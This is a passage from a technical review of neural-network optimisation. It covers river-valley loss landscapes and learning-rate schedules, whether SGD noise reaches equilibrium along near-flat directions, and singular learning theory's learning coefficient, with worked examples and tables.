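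Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BSFA*, used this difference to speed up training. In a small transformer, tripling the non-dominant part of each step made the loss fall considerably faster, while tripling the whole step made training diverge. Changing the size of the dominant part hardly affected the speed, though making it larger caused more spikes in the loss. Halving the dominant part and quadrupling the rest let an 18-layer image network reach in 50 epochs the test accuracy that normally took 200. Language models with 72 and 134 million weights trained about twice as fast with this method as with AdamW. For the language models, the researchers estimated the dominant subspace from recent updates instead of computing Hessian eigenvectors.

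*Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (Dimlioglu, Topollai and Choromanska, 2026) extends the result to local SGD, in which several machines start from the same weights, each take a few steps on their own data, and then average their weights. The experiment used four machines and five steps between averages. Keeping only the dominant part of the averaged update stalled training, while keeping only the rest closely matched the full method. The machines' weights differed because of their different random batches, and these differences spanned a substantial fraction of the gradient's dominant part, which supports the explanation by noise.

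### Two meanings of "bulk"

Papers on this subject use the word "bulk" for two different subspaces. Song and colleagues mean the non-dominant subspace, which is everything outside the top k eigenvectors, and training works there. Belrose and Scherlis mean the unmoved subspace, where training fails.

When Belrose and Scherlis confined training to unmoved directions, their digit classifier made no progress unless the subspace included about 4,000 of the 4,810 dimensions of parameter space. When they confined training to about 750 directions along which it amplifies small changes, or to about 1,000 along which it shrinks them, the final test loss was almost as good as usual.

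These results are compatible with those of Song and colleagues. Removing ten dominant directions from this classifier would leave 4,800. Training would not move the weights along about 3,000 of those. The other 1,800 or so have less curvature than the top ten, but enough for training to move the weights along them. Presumably most of the model's improvement comes from movement along these intermediate directions.

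### A river at the bottom of a valley

The loss ½(1000x² + y²) has the shape of a long valley, with steep walls and a floor that slopes gently toward the minimum. In *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) propose that the loss has a similar shape, which they call a river valley, during pretraining, the main stage of training a language model. The river is a curve along the valley floor, and at each point on it the gradient points in the direction of lowest curvature.

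Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, study a version with two weights:

ℓ(x, y) = c(y) + ½a(y)x²

Here c(y) is the height of the floor and a(y) is the curvature of the walls. Suppose the noise in the gradient along x has variance v. Each step multiplies x by 1 − ηa and adds noise of variance η²v, so the variance V of x stops changing when

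V = (1 − ηa)²V + η²v

If ηa is small, this gives V ≈ ηv/(2a), so the oscillation adds ½aV ≈ ηv/4 to the average loss. The curvature a cancels because steeper walls make the oscillation narrower by just enough to compensate. The added loss is proportional to the learning rate.

The weight y moves down the slope of c(y) by a distance that depends on training time t. A high learning rate therefore moves y quickly along the floor but also adds a large loss. The table shows this for c(y) = −0.01y, with a = v = 1 and both weights starting at zero.

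| Learning rate over 1,200 steps | Distance along the floor | Height of the floor there | Added by oscillation | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 throughout | 0.12 | −0.0012 | 0.0025 | 0.0013 |
| 0.1 throughout | 1.20 | −0.0120 | 0.0263 | 0.0143 |
| 0.1 for 1,000 steps, then 0.01 | 1.02 | −0.0102 | 0.0029 | −0.0073 |

The run that keeps the learning rate at 0.1 throughout has the highest loss, although it has moved farthest along the floor. In the last row, lowering the rate cuts the loss by about 0.024 in 200 steps. Movement along the floor during those steps accounts for only 0.0002 of this. The rest comes from damping the oscillation, which had kept earlier progress from showing in the loss.

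Developers of language models use a learning-rate schedule called warmup-stable-decay. The learning rate rises briefly, stays high for most of the run, and falls quickly at the end. The loss typically remains high while the rate is constant, then drops sharply as the rate falls.

Wen and colleagues prove that gradient descent follows the river at a speed proportional to the learning rate, provided the river's direction turns slowly and has much lower curvature than every other direction. For SGD along a straight river, they prove that noise raises the loss by an amount proportional to the learning rate, and that a suitable learning-rate decay at the end of training removes most of this increase.

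### Sloping and level floors

The loss can slope along a direction with zero curvature, because zero curvature only means that the slope doesn't change. In the table's example, the curvature along y is zero everywhere, yet the loss falls at a constant rate.

The two-weight network with loss ½(ab − 1)² has zero loss everywhere on the curve ab = 1, so noiseless gradient descent stops wherever it reaches this curve. *Through the River* (Song, Baek and colleagues, 2025) adds log(1 + exp(−a)) to the loss, which makes the loss along the curve fall as a grows, from 0.31 at a = 1 to 0.007 at a = 5. Training therefore keeps increasing a, but more and more slowly.

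Longer training lowers the loss and changes the model if the valley floor slopes. If the floor is level, the model changes only when something else moves the weights, such as noise where the steepness of the walls varies. This effect can also hinder progress on a sloping floor. Liu and colleagues show that oscillation between the valley walls pushes the weights toward wider parts of the valley, and this push can cancel the effect of the slope where the walls get steeper further down.

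### Tests on language models

Wen and colleagues looked for the valley in a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights. They trained it at a constant learning rate, and also ran a branch in which the rate decayed between 20 and 25 billion tokens. For each run, they computed the loss along the straight line between the weights at 20 billion and 25 billion tokens. With the constant rate, the loss dipped between the two ends, as it would if the ends lay on opposite walls of the valley. With the decaying rate, the loss fell smoothly from the first end to the second.

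For a model of the same size, Liu and colleagues kept most of the schedule fixed and varied the final learning rate. The loss on held-out text was close to 3.145 plus 110 times the final rate, so keeping the rate at its peak of 0.0006 would add about 0.07. The formula failed for very low final rates. The best final rate was about 0.00005, probably because reaching a lower one requires a faster drop, which doesn't leave enough time for the oscillation to die down.

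They also varied the learning rate in the constant phase from 0.0003 to 0.0012 while keeping the same final rate. The validation losses nearly coincided when plotted against the summed learning rate. Both results are consistent with a final loss made up of a floor height set by training time and an oscillation term set by the final learning rate.

Averaging the weights over many steps should also cancel the oscillation. Song, Baek and colleagues tested this with schedule-free AdamW, an optimiser that keeps such an average as it trains. A short decay from a low learning rate sharply reduced the loss of a model trained with ordinary AdamW, but had almost no effect on the loss of one trained with well-tuned schedule-free AdamW. The decay also reduced the schedule-free model's loss when the momentum was poorly chosen.

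The valley may arise because some words are much more predictable than others. Wen and colleagues constructed a toy language in which each city has its own distribution of residents' names. Once the model has learned the correct probabilities p, the curvatures for each city add up to 1 − Σp², before averaging over cities. The sum is 0.9 for ten equally likely names but only 0.02 if one name has probability 0.99 and another has the remaining 0.01. The low-curvature valley floor therefore corresponds to the predictable city, and the steep walls correspond to the unpredictable one.

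They then fine-tuned GPT-2 on sentences about such cities. Compared with a constant learning rate, a decaying one helped more with less predictable names (rank correlation 0.39) and gave slightly worse predictions for the predictable ones. Schedules with similar overall losses may therefore produce models that are better at different things.

### Where the valley ends and the river begins

The proofs assume that a single direction has very low curvature, well below that of every other direction. Real networks are unlikely to satisfy this. A network with several exact symmetries has many directions of zero curvature at a minimum, and the transformer spectrum that Meterez and colleagues measured has a long power-law tail. Wen and colleagues suggest extending the theory to a river with many dimensions, but they leave the analysis to future work.

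The number of wall directions is also uncertain. Liu and colleagues estimate about 5 million, or 4% of the weights, from the slope of 110 in their fit. This is far more than the dominant subspace contains, even if that subspace has a few dozen directions in a language model. The estimate is rough because it relies on a formula for a simplified optimiser without momentum and on one typical noise level for all wall directions.

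The settling law can define the valley's walls and floor without a gap between high and low curvatures. After training time t, directions with λt well above 1 have settled and act as walls, while those with λt below 1 are still part of the floor. The boundary moves toward lower curvature as training continues. The language-model experiments probably can't distinguish this from a valley with a sharp division, because in both cases noise adds a loss that grows with the learning rate, and progress depends on the summed learning rate.

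### Momentum and the speed along the floor

The valley's walls limit the learning rate, and therefore how fast training can move along the floor. In *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape*, Lu, Bian and colleagues (2026) proved that momentum β raises the highest usable learning rate by a factor of about (1 + β)/(1 − β), which is 19 for β = 0.9. They define the learning rate to include the accumulation of past steps. When this rate is fixed, momentum barely changes the speed along the floor, so the acceleration comes from being able to raise the rate.

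Lu and colleagues checked this in a language model with about 20 million weights, trained on short children's stories by SGD. At a learning rate of 0.1, the validation loss was 2.07 both without momentum and with momentum of 0.9. At a rate of 1, training without momentum diverged, while training with momentum reached a loss of 1.78. However, momentum raised the highest usable rate by less than the theory predicts. The curve they fitted to the measured limits rises by a factor of only about 4.6 between momentum of 0 and 0.9. They attribute such departures from the theory to the river's bends and curvature and to gradient noise.

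### Where a run stops

If the valley floor still slopes downward when training ends, the final weights lie partway along it, at a point that depends on the length of the run and the learning-rate schedule. The final loss may not reflect how far along the floor the weights have moved. Wen and colleagues trained models with 600 million weights on 50 billion tokens, using either a warmup-stable-decay schedule, which includes a long phase at a constant learning rate, or a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate gradually throughout. The two models reached similar validation losses. The researchers then trained each model on another 50 billion tokens, trying both schedules. The model first trained with the warmup-stable-decay schedule ended with the lower loss in both cases.

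With the paper's settings, and ignoring warmup, the constant-phase schedule has a summed learning rate about 1.7 times that of the cosine schedule. The simplest explanation is that the constant-phase model had moved farther along the low-curvature directions after the first half, and that the cosine model had offset this by oscillating less.

Such a difference could matter more on new inputs. In the two-feature regression, where w₂ is the low-curvature direction, longer training barely changed the training loss but greatly reduced the loss on new inputs. None of the language-model experiments measured behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, so the size of this effect in large models is unknown.

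## Does the noise of stochastic gradient descent bring near-flat directions to equilibrium?

The settling law gives the average path of the weights, but SGD adds a random error to every step. Copies of a network trained from the same starting weights with different random batches therefore end up with different final weights. With enough training, the distribution of these weights may stop changing and no longer depend on the starting weights. This is called a stationary distribution. If SGD reached one along the near-flat directions, the starting weights would no longer matter there, and SGD would be more like Bayesian inference, whose posterior (the probability of each set of weights given the data) doesn't depend on where training started.

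### One direction with noise

Take a direction with curvature λ and a minimum at x = 0, and let the gradient noise along it have variance v. For small steps, x then follows an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, the standard model of a random walk with a pull toward the centre. Its mean still obeys the settling law, and its variance at training time t is

(ηv/2λ)(1 − exp(−2λt))

Noise therefore does not shorten the memory time of 1/λ. It adds a spread, which takes about as long to level off.

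The final distribution is proportional to exp(−2L/(ηv)), where L = ½λx² is the loss. A Bayesian posterior based on n examples and a flat prior has the same form, exp(−nL). This is one reason to compare SGD with Bayesian inference, but when there are many directions, the forms match only if v is the same in all of them.

The table shows the result of 100,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, first with constant noise and then with noise proportional to the curvature. "Spread" is the standard deviation.

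| Curvature λ | Share of the starting value left | Spread if v = 1 (final value) | Spread if v = λ (final value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | practically none | 0.07 (0.07) | 0.07 (0.07) |
| one thousandth | 37% | 2.1 (2.2) | 0.066 (0.071) |
| one millionth | 99.9% | 3.2 (71) | 0.003 (0.07) |
| 0 | 100% | 3.2 (no limit) | 0 (0) |

Suppose half the runs start at x = 1 and the other half at x = −1. With a curvature of one millionth and constant noise, the two groups overlap so much that it is hard to tell from a run's final position where it started, even though the spread is still far below its equilibrium value of 71. With noise proportional to curvature, the groups don't overlap at all.

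Real gradient noise is closer to the second kind. In the two-weight model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient along w₂ on a single example is the prediction error times x₂. If the errors come from random noise in the answers, the variance of this gradient is proportional to the variance of x₂, which is also the curvature along w₂. Corlouer and Macé (2024), in *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, derive the same proportionality near any point of zero gradient, for models that are linear in their inputs but not necessarily in their weights. For a model that predicts probabilities, the proportionality follows from the definition of the Fisher matrix, which is the covariance of the gradient on a single example when the model's probabilities are the true ones.

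The noise can also vanish. If a network trained with squared errors fits every example perfectly, the gradient is zero on every batch. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, point out that ordinary SGD started at such a minimum stays there, however poorly the network does on new data. Corlouer and colleagues derived stationary distributions for how much of each component a deep linear network has learned. Without noise in the training labels, the distribution is concentrated at the value that training without gradient noise reaches. With label noise, it is roughly exp(−L/T), where L is the loss and T is a constant set by the noise. Language models always have some label noise, because text is never fully predictable.

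### Settling around the minima, then drifting along them

Even along an exactly flat valley floor, the oscillation described earlier pushes the weights toward wider parts of the valley. To see how fast, let the loss be ½a(y)x², and let the noise along x have variance c·a(y) for some constant c. The average of x² then settles at ηc/2. The slope of the loss along y is ½a′(y)x², so each step moves y by an average of

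−η²c a′(y)/4

For example, let a(y) = 1 + y², c = 1 and η = 0.001. After about 1,000 steps, x is largely independent of its starting value, but y has shrunk by only 0.05%. After a million steps, y has shrunk by 39%.

Li, Wang and Arora proved a general version in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (2021). They assume that the minima form a smooth surface with the same number of curved directions at every point. With learning rate η, SGD takes on the order of 1/η steps to settle into a stationary spread around the surface, and on the order of 1/η² steps to move a noticeable distance along it. At η = 0.001, that is about a thousand steps and a million steps, respectively. These counts leave out constants such as the strength of the noise. If averaging over batches of 128 examples cuts the noise variance by a factor of 128, moving the same distance along the surface takes 128 times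 as long.

The drift's effect depends on the noise, and Li and colleagues work out two cases. If the noise is equally strong in all directions, the drift lowers the product of the non-zero curvatures, and the weights also move randomly along the surface. The second case is label noise, in which each training step adds a new random error to the correct answer. The covariance of this noise is proportional to the Hessian. Here the drift lowers the sum of the curvatures, and the random movement along the surface vanishes in the limit of small learning rates.

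Drift without wandering doesn't by itself erase the influence of the starting point, because different starts may lead to different resting places. Li and colleagues studied linear regression with d coefficients, only a few of them non-zero, and wrote each coefficient as u² − v², where u and v are weights. In this model, however, SGD with label noise finds the true coefficients from almost any start, given enough examples and a small enough learning rate. The number of examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of d. Noiseless training from very large starting weights does much worse. With 1,000 examples and 10,000 coefficients, its expected error is at least 90% of the error from always predicting zero.

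Damian and colleagues extended the label-noise result to larger learning rates, at which the drift penalises the largest curvatures disproportionately. They proved that SGD comes close to a point where the gradient of the loss plus this penalty is nearly zero, but they did not prove that it reaches the same point from every start. The proof requires only that fluctuations in the low-curvature directions have little effect on the drift, so the spread in those directions need not become stationary.

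Momentum speeds up both phases. With η = 0.001 and momentum β = 0.9, the effective learning rate is 0.01, so the estimates fall to about 100 and 10,000 steps. *Flatter, Faster* (Cowsik, Can and Glorioso, 2022) found that raising β toward 1 helps until the two phases take equally long, which happens when 1 − β is proportional to η^(2/3). Beyond that point, the fluctuations across the valley take longer to settle and slow the whole process. The paper's experiments on an 18-layer image network supported this rule.

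Near-flat directions don't clearly belong to either phase. In the theorem, the learning rate η goes to zero while the curvatures stay fixed, so every direction is either curved enough to settle first or exactly flat. But a direction of curvature λ takes about 1/(ηλ) steps to settle. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.000001, that is a billion steps, compared with a million for the drift. If the other constants are around 1, a direction with curvature well below η behaves like part of the surface, and noise-driven drift affects it more than its own weak gradient does.

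### Moving between valleys

A stationary distribution over all the weights would also require SGD to move freely between separate valleys. Li and colleagues note that, at a small learning rate η, the number of steps this takes generally grows exponentially with 1/η. At ordinary learning rates, SGD can move between valleys, but apparently only early in training.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, trained a network on MNIST digits and copied it at various points during training. They continued training each copy with full-batch gradient descent, which descends into the nearest valley, and then compared which test digits the copies got wrong. Copies taken early in the run often made quite different mistakes, but all copies taken after a certain "freezing time" made similar ones. In most settings,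 the freezing time came no later than the point at which the network classified every training digit correctly.

Higher learning rates and smaller batches delayed the freezing, and the networks then ended in flatter valleys on average. Yang and colleagues attribute the freezing to the noise weakening as training reaches flatter regions, until it can't carry the weights over the barriers between valleys. Independent runs from the same starting point ended in several separate clusters, so noise in early training can matter as much as the starting weights. A longer run would not necessarily visit all the clusters.

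### How fast the weights move late in training

In ordinary diffusion, the distance from the start grows as the square root of time. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026) measured how far the weights of several networks moved late in training and fitted a power law relating that distance to the number of steps.

| Network | Exponent of distance against time | Growth in distance when time quadruples |
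|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diffusion, for comparison | 0.5 | 100% |
| Language model, 33 million weights | 0.49 | 97% |
| Language model, 1 million weights | 0.33 | 58% |
| Language model, 15 million weights | 0.32 | 56% |
| Two image networks (ResNet18 and ResNet34) | 0.004 | 0.6% |

They also cite Hoffer and colleagues (2018), who found that under SGD with momentum and weight decay, the distance grew as the logarithm of time. At that rate, if the distance doubles between step 100 and step 10,000, it doesn't double again until step 100 million.

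The runs behind the table covered very little training time. Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained already-trained language models for another 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, which gives t = 0.01. For the image networks, they fitted a new output layer with Adam and then took 2,000 SGD steps at the same learning rate. The tiny exponents for the image networks can't show that the weights had reached a stationary distribution, since even a direction with curvature 10 would have kept over 80% of its starting distance.

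The settling law offers one possible explanation for slow diffusion that doesn't require any exactly flat directions. Suppose the weights start at a minimum and the noise is proportional to the curvature. Each settled direction then adds about the same amount to the squared distance from the minimum, and unsettled directions add less. If the eigenvalues fall as k⁻ᵃ with a above 1, the number of settled directions grows as t^(1/a), so the distance grows as t^(1/(2a)). An exponent of 0.33 corresponds to a = 1.5. If the eigenvalues are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, as in sloppy models, the squared distance grows only as ln t.

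This is at best a candidate explanation, because the tail exponents in the transformer that Meterez and colleagues measured were below 1, which would give ordinary diffusion over a wide range of times. If the explanation is right, slow diffusion means that new directions are still reaching equilibrium, each more slowly than the last. The distance would stop growing once all of them were in equilibrium.

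### A tempered posterior

Hennick and De Baerdemacker attribute the slow movement to exact degeneracy instead. They treat late training as diffusion through a porous material, in which low-loss weights are the pores. The learning coefficient describes how much room the pores provide, and the spectral dimension describes how quickly training spreads through them. The movement is slower than ordinary diffusion when the spectral dimension is smaller than the learning coefficient.

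They write down an equation for the distribution of weights over many runs, modified so that the rate of spreading depends on the past as well as the present. Setting the change to zero gives a local steady state, which with their scaling constant set to 1 is proportional to

exp(−L/D)

where D is a diffusion coefficient computed from the two quantities. The Bayesian posterior for m examples is proportional to the prior multiplied by exp(−mL). So the steady state is a "tempered" version of the posterior, meaning that the likelihood is raised to a different power. That power depends on how easily SGD can spread through the region, so SGD may favour some regions more than the posterior does.

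The derivation assumes large batches, a small learning rate, and a diffusion coefficient that is nearly constant within the region and the same in every direction. The assumption that diffusion is the same in every direction is doubtful for near-flat directions. The argument for it starts from noise proportional to the Hessian and shows that the noise matrix approaches a multiple of the identity as the learning rate falls. This happens because all the matrix's entries shrink toward zero. The ratios between directions stay the same, so a direction with a millionth of another's curvature still gets a millionth of its noise variance. In the first table, the final spread along such a direction is 71 when the noise is equal in every direction and 0.07 when it is proportional to the Hessian, and only the first matches exp(−L/D).

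The main test used a small network that separates two interlocking crescents of points. Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained it from 500 random starts and grouped the solutions into clusters. To approximate the posterior, they used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds equal random noise in all directions to each gradient step. SGD put more of its solutions in one cluster than SGLD did. After they corrected for tempering, the two distributions nearly matched, with a KL divergence of 0.009.

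That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. They chose the length scale in D to make theory and experiment match, and they started SGLD from the best solutions that SGD had found. Each SGD run lasted only about 800 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, or t = 8. If the quadratic law held, more than 92% of the starting value would remain along directions with curvature below 0.01. The spread of solutions over the clusters may therefore come largely from the 500 different starting points.

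The abstract qualifies the local steady state with "if it exists", and the paper leaves open how long SGD would take to reach it. The paper also proves that no stationary distribution exists if the weights keep moving steadily in one direction, however slowly, with nothing to stop them. The sloping valley floors described for language models in the previous section could produce such movement throughout a run.

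### Drift toward more degenerate solutions

Larsson asks what happens when the set of perfect fits is not a smooth surface but has branches and crossings, as singular learning theory allows. An example with two weights is the loss

L = ½x²y⁴

which is zero on the line x = 0 and on the line y = 0. Near the line y = 0 the loss rises only as the fourth power of the distance, so that line is more degenerate and has the lower learning coefficient, ¼ against ½.

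Suppose training starts at x = 0, y = 1, with equal noise in both directions. The noise keeps pushing x slightly away from zero, and the slope of the loss then pushes y downward. In Larsson's limit of small learning rates, with one unit of time equal to 1/η² steps and a noise variance of 2, the drift of y is −2/y, which grows in size without limit as y approaches zero. The weights reach the more degenerate line, y = 0, after half a unit of time on average, or about 500,000 steps at η = 0.001. They then stay on that line but keep moving along it. If x and y had the same exponent, the weights would stop permanently where the two lines cross.

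In general, Larsson's result suggests that the weights move through increasingly degenerate parts of the zero-loss set, ending in the most degenerate part they can reach from their starting point without leaving the set. Weight decay adds a pull toward zero but does not change this pattern. The starting weights still matter because they determine which parts can be reached.

Besides the missing proof of convergence, he leaves open whether the motions on the different parts join into a single process. His method requires a loss without kinks, which rules out ReLU networks. It also requires equal noise in all directions, so it doesn't cover noise proportional to the Hessian, which he names as a case of particular interest. He also raises the question of weights whose loss is close to the minimum but doesn't reach it, which would include most near-flat directions.

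In the example, the change of noise matters a great deal. If the noise along x has variance 2y⁴, proportional to the curvature, the earlier drift formula gives a movement of −2η²y³ per step. After k steps, y is about

1/√(1 + 4η²k)

At η = 0.001, y is still 0.58 after 500,000 steps and 0.22 after 5 million. The pull now weakens near the degenerate line, whereas with equal noise it grew without limit there.

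Corlouer and Macé observed this slowing in simulations with one and two weights. In one landscape, a line of minima with curvature across it led to a more degenerate point. SGD zigzagged along the line toward that point but slowed as it approached and did not reach it in the time simulated. In another landscape, the loss had no curvature in any direction at the line of minima. Every example's gradient was zero there, so the weights stayed where they were throughout the simulation. The Bayesian posterior, in contrast, concentrated around the more degenerate point as the number of examples grew.

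So SGD can stay near degenerate points for much longer than the posterior implies, even when more degenerate points exist. The second landscape is an extreme case, since a real network always has some stiff directions and some noise along them. But Corlouer and Macé's argument about noise applies to one direction at a time, so it still implies limited random movement along near-flat directions in a large network. They also note that large language models are not usually trained to convergence.

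### A flat direction that does equilibrate

Many networks normalise the signals inside a layer, which makes the outputs independent of the overall size r of that layer's weights. Changing r is then an exactly flat direction. The gradient is perpendicular to the weight vector, so every step makes the vector slightly longer, while weight decay makes it shorter. The two effects balance at

r⁴ = ηG²/(2δ)

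where δ is the decay coefficient and G is the typical gradient size at r = 1. The starting size has no effect on this value. With η = 0.1 and δ = 0.0005, common settings for image networks, it fades with a time constant of about 5,000 steps if G stays constant. Sadrtdinov and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics of an Ideal Gas?*, use this balance to describe training in terms of pressure and volume.

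A steady size doesn't mean the rest of the network is in equilibrium. In *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* (Itin, 2026), the balance and a related thermodynamic formula follow from the symmetry alone, so they can hold in a system that is still circulating through its states. Over the periods Itin observed, image networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 showed a measurable difference between forward and backward time, which would be absent in thermal equilibrium. The paper's fluctuation analysis covers directions with positive curvature and leaves flat ones for separate treatment.

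### Which directions settle in a real run

Real runs lower the learning rate at the end, so the stationary spread shrinks while training is still under way. Suppose a run takes 90,000 steps of plain SGD at η = 1/λmax, where λmax is the largest curvature, and then lowers the rate linearly to zero over 10,000 steps. Those last 10,000 steps are equivalent to only 5,000 at the full rate. In directions with curvature above about λmax/5,000, the spread can shrink with the learning rate for most of the decay. In directions with curvature between about λmax/95,000 and λmax/5,000, the weights end up depending little on their starting values but keep much of the spread from the earlier, higher rate. In directions with lower curvature, the weights have not settled by the end of the run.

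In the transformer measured by Meterez and colleagues, more than 90% of the directions had curvature below about a millionth of the largest. Momentum of 0.9 would move the lower boundary only to about that level. By this estimate, SGD noise brings the stiff directions close to a stationary spread but leaves the great majority of directions far from one. Slow drift along them is possible in long runs at high learning rates, but it wouldn't mean they had reached equilibrium.

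Weight decay can erase the starting values along these directions, but the result is very different from a Bayesian posterior, as in the comparison by Izmailov and colleagues. Weight decay pulls the weights close to zero, and the noise there is so weak that they have almost no spread.

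## What does singular learning theory predict about degenerate directions?

SGD noise doesn't make the weights follow a Bayesian posterior along most low-curvature directions. The posterior might still predict well which solutions training finds, and researchers who apply singular learning theory to neural networks hope that it does. The theory describes how the probability of different weights changes as data accumulate, and doesn't model the training process.

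### Prior, posterior and free energy

Bayesian inference starts from a prior φ(w), a probability density over the weights that someone chooses before seeing any data. Comparisons with training often use the distribution of random starting weights as the prior. Let Lₙ(w) be the average error on n examples, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer. The probability of all n answers together is then exp(−nLₙ(w)), and the posterior is

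p(w | data) = φ(w) exp(−nLₙ(w)) / Zₙ

where Zₙ is the integral of the numerator over all weights. Integrating over only a region U of weight space gives Zₙ(U), and the posterior probability of the region is Zₙ(U)/Zₙ. The free energy of the region is Fₙ(U) = −log Zₙ(U). Lower free energy means higher probability, and a difference of 1 changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

A region can have low free energy because its best weights fit the data very well, or because it contains a great many weights that fit almost as well as the best. Watanabe's free-energy formula separates the two. If w* is the best point in the region, then for large n

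Fₙ(U) ≈ nLₙ(w*) + ρ log n − (m − 1) log log n

plus terms that stay bounded as n grows. Here ρ is the learning coefficient and m is a positive whole number called the multiplicity. Papers on the theory write the learning coefficient as λ, but that letter already denotes curvature, which is a different quantity.

In a regular model, different weights always give different predictions and the Fisher matrix has no zero eigenvalues. For such a model, ρ is half the number of weights. All other models are singular, and their ρ can be much smaller.

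The last two terms of the formula come from a volume. The factor exp(−n × excess loss) is close to 1 where the loss exceeds its minimum by much less than 1/n, and negligible where it exceeds it by much more. Apart from the factor exp(−nLₙ(w*)), Zₙ(U) is therefore roughly the volume of weights with excess loss below 1/n. If the volume with excess loss below ε shrinks as

V(ε) ≈ c ε^ρ (−log ε)^(m−1)

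then setting ε = 1/n and taking the negative logarithm gives ρ log n − (m − 1) log log n. This volume law also serves as the definition of ρ and m.

The volume law uses the population loss, which is the average error over unlimited data from the same source. Most of the flat directions in the image network with 11 million weights came from a shortage of pictures, so many of them may not be degenerate in the theory's sense. Directions that come from symmetries of the architecture are degenerate, and so are directions that change only the weights on a pixel that is black in every picture the source can produce.

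### Four examples with two weights

Let both weights lie between −1 and 1, and let V(ε) be the area in which the loss is below ε.

| Loss | V(ε) | ρ | m | Area for ε = 0.01 | Area for ε = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | πε | 1 | 1 | 0.031 | 0.000003 |
| w₁² | 4ε^(1/2) | ½ | 1 | 0.40 | 0.004 |
| w₁⁴ | 4ε^(1/4) | ¼ | 1 | 1.26 | 0.13 |
| w₁²w₂² | 4ε^(1/2)(1 + ½ log(1/ε)) | ½ | 2 | 1.32 | 0.03 |

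The last loss is that of a two-layer network with one weight per layer, whose correct output is always zero. With s = √ε, the loss is below ε when |w₁w₂| < s. If w₁ is between 0 and s, every w₂ qualifies, which contributes an area of s per quadrant. If w₁ is larger, |w₂| can be at most s/w₁, and integrating s/w₁ from s to 1 gives s log(1/s). Each quadrant therefore contributes s + s log(1/s) in total.

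Counting flat directions doesn't give the right coefficients. The losses w₁² and w₁⁴ are both minimized on the line w₁ = 0 and flat along it, but their coefficients differ by a factor of two. Counting zero eigenvalues of the Hessian doesn't work either. The Hessians of w₁⁴ and w₁²w₂² are both zero at the origin, so the rule that works in simple cases, half the number of curved directions, would give ρ = 0 for both.

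The minima of w₁²w₂² form two lines that cross at the origin. Moving from the origin along either line leaves the loss unchanged, but moving diagonally raises it. Near any other point on the lines, the loss is approximately a constant times w₁² or w₂², with ρ = ½ and m = 1. The crossing has the same ρ but a higher multiplicity, so the low-loss area around it shrinks a little more slowly.

For a sum of losses on separate weights, the coefficients add, so w₁² + w₂⁴ has ρ = ¾. For a product w₁²ᵃw₂²ᵇ, the coefficient is the smaller of 1/(2a) and 1/(2b). Watanabe handles other cases with a theorem by Heisuke Hironaka, which guarantees changes of variables that turn the excess loss into such a product. If a new variable u appears in the loss as u²ᵏ and the change of variables multiplies areas by |u|ʰ, then u gives the value (h + 1)/(2k), and ρ is the smallest such value. For w₁² + w₂², set w₁ =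 u and w₂ = uv. The loss becomes u²(1 + v²) and the change multiplies areas by |u|, so k = 1, h = 1 and ρ = 1, as in the table.

Nobody can calculate the learning coefficient exactly for a typical large network. Mathematicians have exact values for a few families, including deep linear networks, and *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper bounds for networks with one hidden layer and smooth activation functions. An exact calculation can also show that a singularity makes no difference to the coefficient. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (Graziani, 2026) studies networks with polynomial activations at singular points of the set of functions they can represent. For one class of these points, the coefficient is exactly half the number of weights that remain after subtracting the symmetries, although one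 would expect it to be lower.

### Which solutions have the highest posterior probability

Suppose two separate solutions, A and B, have the same loss, and A has the lower coefficient. Leaving out the slower terms, the posterior odds in favour of A are

n^(ρ_B − ρ_A)

With coefficients of 7 and 8.5 and 1,000 examples, the odds are about 32,000 to 1 in favor of the more degenerate solution. With enough data, that solution has nearly all the probability.

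If B has lower loss, A still has more probability as long as

n / log n < (ρ_B − ρ_A) / (L_A − L_B)

The left side grows without limit, so B eventually has the higher posterior probability. The theory therefore predicts that, as data accumulate, the posterior can jump from a cruder, more degenerate solution to a more accurate, less degenerate one. Proponents call this a phase transition.

The learning coefficient, ρ, also helps predict the error on new data from the same source. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, quote Watanabe's result that the error of Bayesian prediction exceeds the lowest possible error by about ρ/n, where n is the number of training examples. For a regular model with a million weights and 50,000 examples, the excess would be 10, whereas guessing evenly among ten classes gives a total error of only 2.3. With ρ = 1,000, the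 excess would be 0.02. Degeneracy may therefore explain why networks with so many weights can generalise.

This result doesn't cover inputs from a different distribution, and it doesn't determine where the weights lie along a flat direction of constant degeneracy. With the loss w₁², every point on the line w₁ = 0 has the same loss and the same ρ, so the posterior distribution of w₂ is the same as its prior, as it was for the weights on always-black pixels in the experiments by Izmailov and colleagues. The theory can address the choice between solutions with different degeneracy, which matters for new inputs if the solutions work differently inside.

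A lower coefficient doesn't necessarily mean a simpler function. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, describe a model with a single weight w between 0 and 1 that outputs

w⁸ f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) f₂(x)

where f₁ returns its input unchanged and f₂ is a random lookup table. The coefficient is ½ for f₁ and only 1/16 for f₂, because near w = 0 the output barely depends on w. They think that real networks are less contrived than this, and that for them a low coefficient may go with a simple function, but they present this as a direction for research.

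### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Lau and colleagues define a local learning coefficient by applying the volume law to a small ball around one minimum. A smooth, invertible change of parameters scales volumes by a bounded factor, so it can't alter the exponent.

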